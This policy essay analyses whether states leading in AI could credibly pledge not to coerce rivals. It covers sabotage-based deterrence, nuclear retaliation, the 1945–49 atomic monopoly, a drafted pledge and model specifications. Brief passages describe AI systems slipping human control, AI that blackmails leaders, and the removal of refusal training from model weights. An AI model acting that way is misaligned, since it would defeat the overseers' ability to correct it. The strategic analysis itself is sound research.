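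American officials, by contrast, speak openly of dominance. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the AI Action Plan published that July, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Neither document explains what the United States would refrain from doing with its dominance. The word may mean little more than having the best models and the most customers, though the order lists national security among its aims, alongside human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

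Bessent said in his CNBC interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He added that this competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement. He is probably right, because a government can pursue dominance and still have a person approve every attack. For the same reason, the agreement does little to reassure a country that fears what an American president might choose to do.

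The United States and China have made older promises that apply to AI without mentioning it. Patell and Guest point out that the United States pledged in the UN Charter, and again in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China, to respect other countries' sovereignty. In the communiqué, both countries also declared that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. The Charter's ban on threats of force applies to a threatened missile strike whether or not AI guides the missiles. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a cyber-attack that freezes bank accounts, or a threat to cut a country off from AI services.

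### The proposal to deter by sabotage

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace during the development of advanced AI relies on threats. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in 2025 and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Mazarr describes and criticises the idea in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

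The argument is that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would endanger every country if it lost control of the system and could dominate its rivals if it kept control. Either way, the rivals would do better to sabotage the project than to wait. They could secretly corrupt the training of its models or, if necessary, attack its data centres. Since every government can follow this reasoning, none should try for a monopoly.

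In a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If so, a non-coercion pledge is useless. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could earn trust by showing restraint.

Mazarr, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argues that the threat of sabotage is neither believable nor safe. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A threatened state might also race harder to build superintelligence, which it could then use to prevent the attack. He also thinks the Cold War analogy is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither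 superpower could disarm the other by striking first, whereas deterrence by sabotage depends on both being ready to strike first.

The point about hundreds of sites counts strongly against bombing but less against covert sabotage, which might need to reach only one important project. Even so, sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, and the saboteur would have to keep succeeding. The lack of a clear threshold is the more serious problem, because a government would have to rely on uncertain intelligence about software when deciding whether to risk war.

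Threatening sabotage is a form of coercion. A state that had pledged not to coerce rivals with advanced AI could still threaten to bomb a rival's data centre, but not to disable it with an AI-designed cyber-attack. Governments that rely on sabotage to deter a bid for dominance would therefore have to refuse the pledge or insist on an exception.

### Promising not to attack AI projects

As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China make "formal commitments not to preempt the other's AI progress". Washington could adopt this as official doctrine and be open about how it complies. Mazarr also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others do not think it means to subjugate them. This second suggestion is close to a non-coercion pledge, but Mazarr gives it one sentence and does not propose wording for a pledge.

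Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and relies more on resilience. The United States would disperse, hide and defend its AI facilities, keep spare capacity, and protect its power grid and other infrastructure. It would also watch foreign progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. These measures would make a rival's promise easier to believe, because a rival that expects an attack to fail has less reason to break its word.

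The proposal depends on advanced AI arriving gradually. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with new discoveries taking years to test and manufacture. No single step would then be worth a war, so a promise not to attack would be easy to keep. Mazarr accepts that this could change if leaders saw a decisive threshold approaching. A state would then most need its rival's promise to hold, but the rival, if it was about to lose, would also have the most reason to break it.

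Other RAND work puts even less weight on promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) addresses the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Its aim is to avoid disaster during the transition, not to win the race or slow it. In an earlier chapter for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller treated reassurance as something to use alongside defence and threats. Defence works even if nobody believes what the defender says. But weapons for countering a rival's AI-enabled forces may look to that rival like preparations for an attack, so defence may create a need for reassurance.

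### Promising not to threaten a rival's survival

Patell and Guest come closer to addressing coercion. They define restraint as a US strategy of choosing not to pose an existential threat to adversaries, even if US AI systems would by default let it "easily trample them". By trampling they mean using a decisive strategic advantage to undermine a country's survival. Their definition does not cover preserving a balance of AI capabilities or refraining from building superintelligence, which are other ways to calm rivals.

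One proposal includes a public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine other countries' sovereignty. This vow is broader than the proposal's own definition of restraint. If it also covered threats, it would be close to a general non-coercion pledge, though the proposal would not rely on it alone.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, because even a preventive war that the United States won would be extremely damaging. This is their reply to the objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. They also note that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

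Their most useful argument is that a promise can prevent war without removing all of a rival's fear. The rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to trample others. If the rival puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 40%, the overall danger is 12%. If it would start a preventive war only above 10%, a pledge that lowered the last figure to 30% would be enough, since it would reduce the danger to 9%. But if the rival were certain that the United States was about to gain such an advantage, the same pledge would leave the danger at 30%. A modest promise is therefore most useful early, while the rival still has other reasons to doubt the threat.

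A rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case it needs to trust the promise only until it catches up.

### Three kinds of promise

These statements and proposals concern three different acts, which are attacking a rival's AI projects, letting machines make military decisions, and coercing other states.

| Statement or proposal | Who would be bound | What it covers | Kind of promise |
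|---|---|---|---|
| Lima understanding, 2024 | United States and China | Human control over nuclear use | Not to delegate decisions |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Talks and communication | None of the three |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Both, by the American account | Human involvement in military decisions | Not to delegate decisions |
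| Chinese papers, 2021 and 2023 | Nobody; advice to all states | Hegemony, interference and sovereignty | Not to coerce, as a principle only |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Nobody | Sabotage of a bid for dominance | The opposite of a promise not to attack |
| Mazarr | United States and China | Pre-emption of AI progress; some restraint in use | Mainly not to attack AI projects |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Nobody | Resilience and defence | None of the three |
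| Patell and Guest | United States | Threats to a rival's survival | Not to coerce, in the most extreme cases |

Governments have found it easiest to promise not to delegate decisions to machines, probably because this restricts the machines more than the governments themselves. Such promises could prevent a disaster that no government wants, but they provide almost no evidence of a government's aims.

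A mutual promise not to attack AI projects would favor the leading state by protecting its lead, since that state has the most to lose from sabotage and the least need to commit it. The trailing state would give up what might be its last chance to keep the leader from becoming able to coerce it. It could reasonably ask for a non-coercion pledge in return, much as countries without nuclear weapons asked for negative security assurances during the NPT negotiations.

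## Would a promise hold if one state pulled far ahead in AI?

If a trailing state gave up its chance to sabotage the leader's AI projects, it would need the leader's pledge to hold later, when the leader could break it more easily. The nuclear record contains little direct evidence that it would hold. The nuclear states made most of their pledges while at least one rival could still do them serious harm. Even the countries that received negative security assurances had some leverage, because the nuclear states wanted them to stay in the NPT. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage in AI might not need anything from other states, which would leave them without such leverage.

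### How a lead undermines a promise

Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, in which a state that pulls ahead gains more from breaking its promise while other states lose their means of punishing it. The leading state's record also becomes a poorer guide to what it will do, because a government that behaved well when others could stop it may behave differently once they can't. Fixed penalties matter less too. A penalty worth a tenth of a country's annual income would be worth only a hundredth if AI made its economy ten times larger.

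The other difficulty is that the leader's aims may change, which is the type shift problem described earlier. In Patell and Guest's formal version, a rival knows that the leader is benign today but thinks it might turn aggressive later. The rival waits only if the chance of that change is no higher than what it would lose in a preventive war divided by what it would lose if the leader dominated it. If it would lose 30 in a war and 100 under domination, it would tolerate a 30% chance. A government could therefore fail to reassure its rivals even if it convinced them that it is sincere.

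### What costly signals could still do

A public vow restrains a leading state only if the state would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination. Patell and Guest expect that even a dominant state would lose something by breaking its vow, since its leaders might prefer leading an admired and prosperous country to ruling a resentful world. They doubt that this alone would be enough to make the state keep its word.

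The vow would also reveal little about the leader's aims, because in the model an aggressive state refuses to make it only if two conditions both hold. First, the penalty for breaking the vow must exceed the gains from domination by at least the cost of a war. Second, the state must prefer fighting at once to leaving its future advantage unused, as it might if it expected rivals to catch up.

Sunk and installment costs don't make the promise believable because, as explained earlier, an aggressive state would pay more than a benign one to avoid an early attack. Patell and Guest see one small use for sunk costs, because voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the government spent heavily to make it believable.

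They prefer reducible costs, such as a deposit that is refunded if the state keeps its promise. These work even if voters don't care about the promise and foreign governments have lost their influence. But the deposit has to be larger than the gains from domination, and no government has ever made one that large.

The most complete reassurance would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that leaves the state unable to dominate others even if it later wants to. The guarantee would hold even if the temptation grew or a new president took office, because the state would still lack the ability. It is also the hardest measure to carry out and to prove. If rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, Patell and Guest think the United States would need several of these measures together to reassure them, and probably technical breakthroughs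 as well.

### The earlier example with a larger prize

In the earlier example, a rival saw a 40% chance that the leader was hostile, and the rival would attack if it put the chance of coercion above 30%. A hostile leader stood to gain 10 from coercion, so a promise that cost 12 to break was enough to deter it. Suppose a decisive lead raises the gain to 100 and cuts the cost of breaking the promise to 3, because nobody can punish the leader any longer.

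| What the rival expects | Hostile leader's gain from breaking the promise | Chance of coercion | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisive lead | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0% | Waits |
| A decisive lead for certain | 100 − 3 = 97 | 40% | Attacks |
| A 20% chance of a decisive lead | 97 with the lead, −2 without it | 40% × 20% = 8% | Waits |
| The same, but half of benign leaders would turn hostile with the lead | 97 with the lead, −2 without it | 70% × 20% = 14% | Waits |
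| An 80% chance of a decisive lead | 97 with the lead, −2 without it | 40% × 80% = 32% | Attacks |

The promise fails completely if the leader's advantage is decisive, which is the case people worry about most, but it can still prevent a war. Without the promise, a hostile leader would coerce the rival whether or not its lead was decisive, and the chance of coercion would stay at 40%. With the promise, the rival has to fear coercion only if the lead is decisive, so it waits as long as it puts the chance of a decisive lead at 75% or less.

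This result depends on the rival's threshold staying at 30%. Domination by a state with superintelligence might be far worse than ordinary coercion. If the rival would lose 400 from it instead of 100, and would still lose 30 from a war, the threshold would fall to 7.5%, and even an 8% chance of domination would be too high.

### The case that no promise would be enough

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make the strongest case against relying on promises. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might escape nuclear deterrence. They think a small lead could become a huge one once AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Most leading AI companies are planning to automate research in this way, so other governments cannot base their security on the hope that those plans will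 fail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

They also warn that a state that hands AI research over to machines could lose control of the resulting system. Even a sincere government cannot make promises on behalf of a system it no longer controls. Hendrycks and Khoja note that America's allies would also have reason to worry.

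In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once international pressure no longer worked. The United States has also sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and China knows this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption in a formal model. A state in a nuclear standoff can risk waiting because it could still retaliate after an attack, but the loser of the model's AI race cannot retaliate, so waiting doesn't protect it.

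These arguments are convincing if the rival is sure that a decisive lead is coming. It may well become surer as AI improves, but governments may be slow to be convinced. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it. They also find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed opponent over apparently harmless research, though they think an obvious surge in the opponent's AI could change that.

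Delaney adds that a state sure of winning might still suffer heavy losses. A confrontation with China could divert resources from a booming American economy, end profitable trade and put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. The prize might then be worth much less than 100.

### Would rivals still be able to retaliate?

A rival's surviving nuclear weapons would be the largest of those costs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, the political scientist who distinguished tied hands from sunk costs, argued in a 2025 chapter for RAND that this is unlikely.

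Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now it can deter an invasion because it could destroy cities without first defeating an army. American superiority hasn't made it give up its nuclear programme. Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, in which strength counts most, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome, even if its rival has a richer economy or a better army built with AI.

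To escape retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or intercept nearly all of those that survived. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. AI might improve the odds, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate them.

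Even a small chance of failure could deter the leader from striking. If the leader values domination at 100 and retaliation at −1,000, a strike is worth trying only if the leader is at least 91% sure that it will work. Missing a single missile submarine could make the strike fail, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads, as the Carnegie Endowment's Sam Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast.

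Missile defence would face similar difficulties, because the rival could add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leader's country. A cyber-attack on the links that carry launch orders would work only for a while, because the rival could protect them by isolating its computers and using printed tables of random codes. If it used each code only once, the secrecy of its messages would not depend on any mathematical problem that AI might solve.

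Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that first strikes have been too expensive, not physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles has the advantage. But if AI took over most engineering work, the leader might pay only $100,000 for an interceptor while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile. The leader could then also afford to search for submarine wakes with radar satellites and follow the submarines with underwater drones.

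Pimpale's own forecast, that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, is less dramatic than this illustration. A tenfold drop would bring the price of the interceptor down only to that of the missile. Cheaper hardware also would not let the leader rehearse a first strike, and interceptors in space could not stop a bomb in a shipping container. But Pimpale does show that the rival might become unable to afford countermeasures, a possibility Fearon largely overlooks.

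Rapid progress is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument, because he expects rivals to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States formally began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, a rival might not have time to build new forces. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, agrees that such a rapid advance could change the outlook for nuclear deterrence. Fearon replies that the leader would also need time to build factories, produce weapons and train crews. The rival would therefore have some warning, and could deploy decoys much faster than submarines.

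Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He questions whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A rival may therefore need reassurance even if Fearon is right.

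Without reassurance, a state that had fallen behind in AI might take dangerous steps to protect its ability to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that threatened governments might let more people order a nuclear launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. Both would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. A believable promise not to coerce rivals could make such measures seem less necessary.

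Fearon's case is persuasive as long as AI advances slowly enough for rivals to respond. The leader would then still face devastating retaliation if it tried to conquer or destroy a well-armed nuclear rival, whatever it had promised. But the threat of nuclear retaliation protects only a state's most important interests. Goldstein and Salib expect that an AI superpower could win proxy wars and push rivals out of disputed regions, because nobody would start a nuclear war over the South China Sea. A country is even less likely to start one over a frozen payment system. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument applies to them only if a nuclear ally is willing to take risks for them. A non-coercion pledge would therefore matter most for smaller acts of coercion and for countries without nuclear weapons.

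### The American atomic monopoly

The nearest precedent for a large lead in AI is the period when only the United States had the atomic bomb, from the summer of 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States had not pledged not to use the bomb for coercion, so these years can show how a leader behaved without a pledge but not whether it would have kept one.

| Dispute | What Washington wanted | Role of the bomb | Result |
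|---|---|---|---|
| London talks, September 1945 | Changes to the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria | The secretary of state hoped it would make Moscow more flexible, but made no open threat | No agreement |
| Iran, 1946 | Withdrawal of Soviet troops | Truman later claimed to have sent an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one | The troops left by May |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control of atomic energy, with no veto over punishments | The United States offered to give up its bombs once controls were working | Moscow refused |
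| Berlin, 1948 to 1949 | An end to the Soviet blockade | Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain, without atomic bombs | An airlift supplied the city, and Moscow lifted the blockade |

Washington never threatened an atomic attack to force Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe, or when communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948. Nor did it threaten one to make Moscow stop building its own bomb, a demand that would have preserved the American monopoly. The Baruch Plan might also have preserved it, but only if Moscow had agreed.

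The small stockpile explains much of this restraint. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, when only about 30 of its aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The United States therefore had a monopoly on the bomb but not a decisive strategic advantage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes early American nuclear policy as an effort to lock in the country's lead, partly by building many more weapons.

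Public opinion probably mattered too. Most Americans had approved of the bombings of Japan, but they wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to under 2 million in 1947. An ultimatum to Moscow would have risked another world war, this time against a recent ally. Truman also had scruples about the bomb. In July 1948 he told advisers that it "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", according to the diary of David Lilienthal, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission.

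American aims were also limited. The government wanted to rebuild Western Europe and Japan and to stop Soviet power from spreading, and it could do most of this with money and alliances. It also thought it had more time than it did. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A government that expects its lead to last has less reason to use it quickly, so an AI leader whose rival was only months behind would feel more pressure to act.

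These causes all favoured restraint, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The shortage of bombs cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States still made no atomic ultimatum as its stockpile grew. A similar shortage is the least likely of these causes to restrain a state leading in AI, which could copy a trained system onto every suitable computer it had. That state's aims and its public's dislike of war might still hold it back, but both can change.

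The Soviet response to the American nuclear monopoly is modestly encouraging. Stalin had no American promise to rely on, yet he did not launch a preventive war. He sped up his own bomb project and blockaded Berlin. However, his forces had no practical way to destroy American bomb factories, whereas a state that fell behind in AI could at least try to sabotage the leader's data centres.

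## What would a non-coercion pledge have to say, and what could back it?

The United States made no promise about its atomic monopoly, so other governments had no text to hold it to. A state leading in AI could declare in advance what it would not do. The draft below is the author's illustration, and no government has proposed it.

1. We will not use advanced AI, or any capability that AI did much to create, to coerce another state. Coercing a state means doing or threatening serious harm to it, or to its officials, companies or people, in order to change what it does.
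2. We will not disable another state's power, water, payment or nuclear command systems through computer networks, whatever our purpose and whether or not AI played a part.
3. These promises cover threats and secret acts. If another state asks whether one of our statements was a threat, we will answer publicly.
4. They protect every state, and every territory that has its own government.
5. We may use these capabilities, or threaten to, in order to stop an armed attack on us or on an ally that asks for help. We will use them only against the forces taking part, only until the attack ends, and never against nuclear command.
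6. We will not ask companies to do what we have promised not to do, and we will forbid them to do it on their own.
7. We may withdraw only after a year's public notice.

### What the clauses would cover

Clause 1 depends on a government's purpose, which the government can deny, as American diplomats did when Belarus complained about sanctions. It also depends on the word "serious". Few people would call a two-hour power cut serious, but twenty of them in a month might persuade a country to drop a tariff. Clause 2 avoids both problems by naming the prohibited acts. But a government could treat any act missing from the list as permitted, so the draft also needs Clause 1's general promise.

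The definition mentions officials and companies because a leader could blackmail a finance minister or threaten a chipmaker without demanding anything of the state itself.

Deciding which capabilities to include is harder. Patell and Guest point out that AI could help invent weapons that contain no AI. If AI helps design most new weapons, clause 1 will eventually cover most of an arsenal, and governments will be tempted to read "did much to create" very narrowly. A promise limited to AI systems that choose targets or break into networks would be easier to apply, but it would not cover a missile that AI designed. Clause 2 drops the AI test, so a victim has to show only what happened and who did it. It leaves out bombs and missiles because armed forces would be unlikely to accept a ban on all wartime attacks on power stations.

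Clause 3's duty to answer questions is meant for remarks like James Baker's to Iraq in 1991, which left the listener to imagine the threat. A government that had to answer publicly would either withdraw the threat or admit to it. But a leader could also shut down a replica of a foreign power grid in front of invited journalists and say nothing, and no wording can stop other countries from drawing conclusions about what the state can do.

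Clause 4 would probably cause the most trouble between the two leading AI powers. China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces, so a Chinese pledge that protected only "states" would leave out the place that most needs it. China would probably refuse to sign a pledge that also covered territories.

### How exceptions could empty the promise

As the nuclear assurances show, an exception for allies or rule-breakers can remove protection from the countries most likely to need it. A government drafting an AI pledge would want at least five exceptions, but the draft contains only two, for self-defence and allies.

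| Exception | Why a government would want it | How it could empty the promise | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | It will not give up a means of stopping an attack | It could call an intrusion into its networks an attack, or strike first at an attack it only expects | Armed attacks that have begun |
| Allies | Small countries may rely on its help | It could decide afterwards who was an ally | A published list of allies, and a public request from the one under attack |
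| Answering smaller attacks | Rivals could otherwise harass it without fear | Each side could present its attacks as answers to the other's | Replies by other means, such as sanctions |
| Rule-breakers | It wants to reward good conduct | It would judge who had broken the rules | None |
| Dangerous AI projects | It fears that a rival will dominate it or lose control of an AI system | It could sabotage any competitor | Only with the agreement of other states |

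The exception for allies is easy to stretch. The Trump administration partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping another country defend itself, and Patell and Guest note that a state could use the same argument to justify overwhelming a rival with AI.

Each added exception also makes a pretext easier to find. Suppose a hostile government has a one-in-four chance of finding a plausible pretext under any given exception. Its chance of finding at least one is 44% with two exceptions and 76% with all five. These figures assume that the pretexts are independent. A government that can choose when to act could have better odds.

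### A secret weakness in encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to newer encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

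The companies did not describe what an attacker could do with these weaknesses. Suppose a government learned of a worse weakness, kept it secret, and could use it to read and forge another country's encrypted messages.

| What the government does | Does the draft forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Reads diplomats' messages | No, because spying makes no demand |
| Threatens to publish a minister's messages unless the minister changes a vote | Yes, under clause 1 |
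| Forges payment orders until banks have to stop trading, and demands the end of a tariff | Yes, under clauses 1 and 2 |
| Does the same to weaken the country, and demands nothing | Yes, but only under clause 2 |
| Keeps the weakness in reserve | No |

The gap in the last row matters most, because a rival has to worry about what the government might do later. Another clause could require the government to get such weaknesses repaired, but intelligence agencies would resist it, and outsiders couldn't check which weaknesses they had kept. Even a clear breach of the pledge might go unnoticed. A well-forged payment order looks genuine, for example, so the victim might spend months looking for a fault in its own banks.

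There are good reasons for secrecy here, which makes it harder for a rival to interpret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. The December findings concern encryption that people rely on, and publishing the methods would have helped criminals before anyone could switch. But a foreign government sees only that American companies found a way to attack widely used encryption, told Washington and kept the details from everyone else, much as a state collecting weapons would.

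The public warning is better evidence of restraint than any pledge would be. A government that planned to exploit the weakness would want foreigners to keep using the affected encryption, so the United States reduced what it could gain from the discovery by urging a faster switch. It also had selfish reasons, since its own networks needed protection and, as Anthropic and OpenAI observed, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A rival that has replaced its encryption need not care about the motive. However, the two companies do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and poorer countries may take far longer.

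### Cutting off AI services

Suppose that a country's hospitals, ports and tax office depend on AI services from companies in the leading state. The leading state threatens to end the services in a week unless the country drops a tax on foreign technology firms. Clause 1 covers this threat if losing the services would do serious harm. The leading state would answer that it was harming nobody and only declining to sell something.

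That answer is reasonable in some cases. A state that never sold AI to a country is not coercing it, and neither is one that ends a contract with long notice because it fears espionage. Threatening to shut down a hospital's systems within days unless parliament changes a law is different, because the threat works only through the harm it would do. Export controls on AI chips fall in between. China already calls such measures coercive, and the United States would reject any pledge that clearly banned them.

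A required notice period might protect countries better than a more precise definition of coercion. If a country would lose $50 million for each day without AI services and needs 200 days to replace them, it would lose about $9.7 billion with only a week's notice. With a year's notice, it could change suppliers or run a freely downloadable model on its own computers before the services ended. It would still have to pay for the change, but the leading AI country would have much less to threaten it with.

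Governments would also want to be able to cut off a country that had invaded its neighbour. The draft doesn't allow this, because clause 5 permits action only against the forces taking part. An exception for "aggressors" would leave the leader to decide who counted as one. Requiring a UN Security Council vote would take that decision away from the leader, but any of the five permanent members could then protect an aggressor with its veto.

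Everyone would at least know who had stopped the services, but they would argue about whether that counted as coercion. The pledge's wording is fairly clear about a secret weakness in encryption, but the victim may never learn that the weakness exists.

### What could outsiders observe?

Rivals judge a nuclear pledge partly by looking at silos, submarines and stored warheads. In a chapter of RAND's 2025 collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that rivals have much less to observe with AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and the same systems serve both. Inspectors who saw enough to tell the uses apart would also see military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections avoid this problem because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

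Long-range rockets show how such a difference can arise. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed their nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, where they might survive an attack, while the space launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. This let outsiders tell the two apart, although neither government had made the change for that purpose.

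Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make military and civilian technology harder to tell apart. A military could convert a civilian drone network in hours, when this once took months, because most of the change is in software. They want the leading states and companies to keep military AI recognisable by running it on separate hardware or isolated networks and marking it with digital watermarks.

This would help a rival count military systems, but it would do less for a non-coercion pledge, because a government that meant to coerce others secretly would use an unmarked civilian model. The December discoveries came from companies testing their own unreleased models, and no marker on military systems would have revealed them. Satellites can find large data centres, but a building full of chips looks the same whether it is used to design drugs or to search for flaws in a foreign payment system. Patell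 and Guest add that a rival would need to know both that the systems it can see are harmless and that no others are hidden.

### Measures that could back the promise

Patell and Guest also provide the best-developed list of practical measures. The list is meant for threats to a country's survival, so some items are poorly suited to lesser coercion. The table's judgements about visibility and speed apply to a non-coercion pledge.

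| Measure | What a rival could see | How quickly the United States could reverse it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | The published text, and how public models behave | Hours for the text, perhaps days or weeks for a model | The developer |
| Rules for using AI inside government | The rules, and any published audits | As soon as an official with authority signs new ones | Officials and contractors |
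| Oversight of secret programmes | The rules, but not the programmes | Quickly if the rule is a directive, slowly if it is a law | The Defense Department |
| Stronger war powers for Congress | The law and the votes | Slowly, though a president can reinterpret a law in a day | The president |
| AI chips abroad as a bond | The site, the chips and their electricity use | Only by seizing or replacing the chips | The whole government |

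#### Model specifications

A model specification could instruct an AI system to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest think this would have some value as a signal even if the government could easily get around it. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

Published specifications already contain related promises. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists red lines that apply "across all deployments", including that its models must never facilitate "critical and high severity harms" such as crimes against humanity. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company also opposes AI whose control is "concentrated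 in the hands of a few". These statements would count against helping a dictator commit atrocities, but it is much less clear that they would stop a model from helping an elected government close a foreign port for a day.

Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution, is more direct about power. The January 2026 version forbids Claude models to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. That would cover an attempt at world domination but probably not pressure over a tariff. The constitution applies to the company's general-access models, so a rival could not assume that it governed a version built for a special purpose.

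A rival can test a public model by asking it thousands of times to help plan coercion, but this would reveal little about the version that an intelligence agency uses. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully meet its new specification, so even the public versions may not follow it fully. OpenAI could also change the specification almost as easily as a state can retarget a missile, and the company calls it "an evolving document".

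Relying on a model to enforce the pledge also conflicts with safety. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent among the values behind the new version, and Mowshowitz reports a new section that requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Most safety researchers want this, since a model that resists correction could be dangerous. But a model that accepts correction from the people in charge of it cannot hold them to a promise. Patell and Guest see the same difficulty in any attempt to make respect for sovereignty permanent, and warn that the technique could also make bad principles permanent.

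#### Rules inside government

Agencies could limit access to models whose usual refusals have been removed, record who removed them and why, and follow a public procedure before changing the models' specification. An official who wanted to plan an attack on a foreign grid would then need signatures and would leave records. Military planning rules can create similar internal friction. The agencies' rules would restrain a faction or an impatient official better than a president who could change them. Published rules would reassure a rival only if there were also evidence that agencies followed them, such as regular reports from an auditor with a reputation to lose.

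#### Secret programmes

New weapons that AI helped design would probably fall under Special Access Programs, the Defense Department's arrangements for its most sensitive secrets. The secretary of defence can waive normal reporting on some of these programs, so that only the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff of each relevant congressional committee learn the details. Patell and Guest would bar such waivers for weapons derived from AI, and would have the department affirm that it will use them only in response to aggression.

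More people in Congress could then object or leak. But the affirmation is itself a no-first-use pledge for AI weapons, so it is open to the usual doubts about such pledges. Announcing new rules for these weapons might also convince rivals that the weapons are about to arrive. Patell and Guest accept this risk because they think the announcement would be fairly weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

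#### War powers

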